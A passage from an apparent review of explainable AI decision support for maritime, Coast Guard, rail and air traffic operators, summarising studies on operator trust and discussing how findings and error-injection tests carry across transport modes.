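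*Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) studies shore staff in search and rescue, which is related to traffic control but separate from it. The researchers designed tools with the staff on watch, who voted for automatic data entry as their top category, much as controllers asked for explanations they could put in reports. The prototype suggests questions for a distress call and highlights the part of the call that each piece of generated text is based on. It also underlines doubtful transcriptions, such as "no, ours" for "no oars".

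The staff liked being able to check the source, but some people suggested hiding the live transcript during a call to reduce distraction and bias. The prototypes were not working software, and Haque and colleagues left testing their effectiveness for later.

### What seafarers said about an AI assistant

*From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a survey of maritime professionals on explainable AI. Participants would look at radar images, say what they would do, and then see the decision of a "maritime assistant" with the main factor behind it. Questionnaires would cover trust and satisfaction. The paper presents the survey's design but no results.

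The survey results appeared in September 2026 in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026). Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of the respondents were captains or officers of the watch, and some were students. They answered as people aboard a ship, so the survey is only indirect evidence about officers on shore.

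Respondents found the assistant easy to understand but gave neutral answers about trusting it. Their trust hardly differed between a simple encounter and a crowded one. They generally said seeing the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because its advice was always correct and most of them had already chosen well.

We can't tell from the survey whether the explanations helped, because every respondent saw them. The explanations gave importance scores for the ship's speed and rudder, but a master can't learn anything about the other vessel from those scores. In their written answers, respondents raised concerns about faulty sensors, false GPS signals and junior officers who might stop judging traffic for themselves. These are good errors to introduce deliberately in a later trial.

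### What carries over from air traffic control

Rail already borrows from other industries. *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers seven principles for railways, drawn first from 187 papers with a focus on cars, healthcare and aviation, and then from interviews with experts. Borrowing makes sense for problems that aren't specific to aircraft. Missing data can mislead operators in every mode of transport, so showing what the system checked and providing an independent source of information should help a rail dispatcher as much as an air traffic controller.

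Controllers' preference for a bare display depends much more on how little time they have. The Spanish flow managers, who were planning the next day's traffic, are a better guide than controllers to rail rescheduling and planned road events. A dispatcher with six minutes can compare three options but, like the flow managers, probably has no use for step-by-step calculations.

Controllers' licences and training also limit what carries over from air traffic control. Requirements for other operators vary by country and employer, so a purchaser can't assume that they have the same checking habits. The rates at which controllers missed conflicts are also not suitable estimates for dispatchers or road operators, who do different work.

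The relative harm of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice may change most. In the invented trial described earlier, an explanation led controllers to accept 63 more right advisories and 20 more wrong ones. If each right rail recommendation saves 5 minutes and each wrong one adds 10, the same change saves 115 minutes overall. An explanation that is too persuasive for air traffic control could therefore be useful in a dispatching centre, provided the wrong recommendations cause only delay.

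Tests that plant errors in the AI's recommendations need a different definition of "wrong" for each mode of transport. For rail, evaluators can simulate several hours of traffic under both the recommended plan and the dispatcher's alternative, including crews and neighbouring areas, and compare the total delay. For roads, they need to measure journey times as well as crashes. For vessels, someone needs to play the ship's master, because a traffic officer who spots a bad recommendation but can't explain the danger by radio may not prevent a collision.
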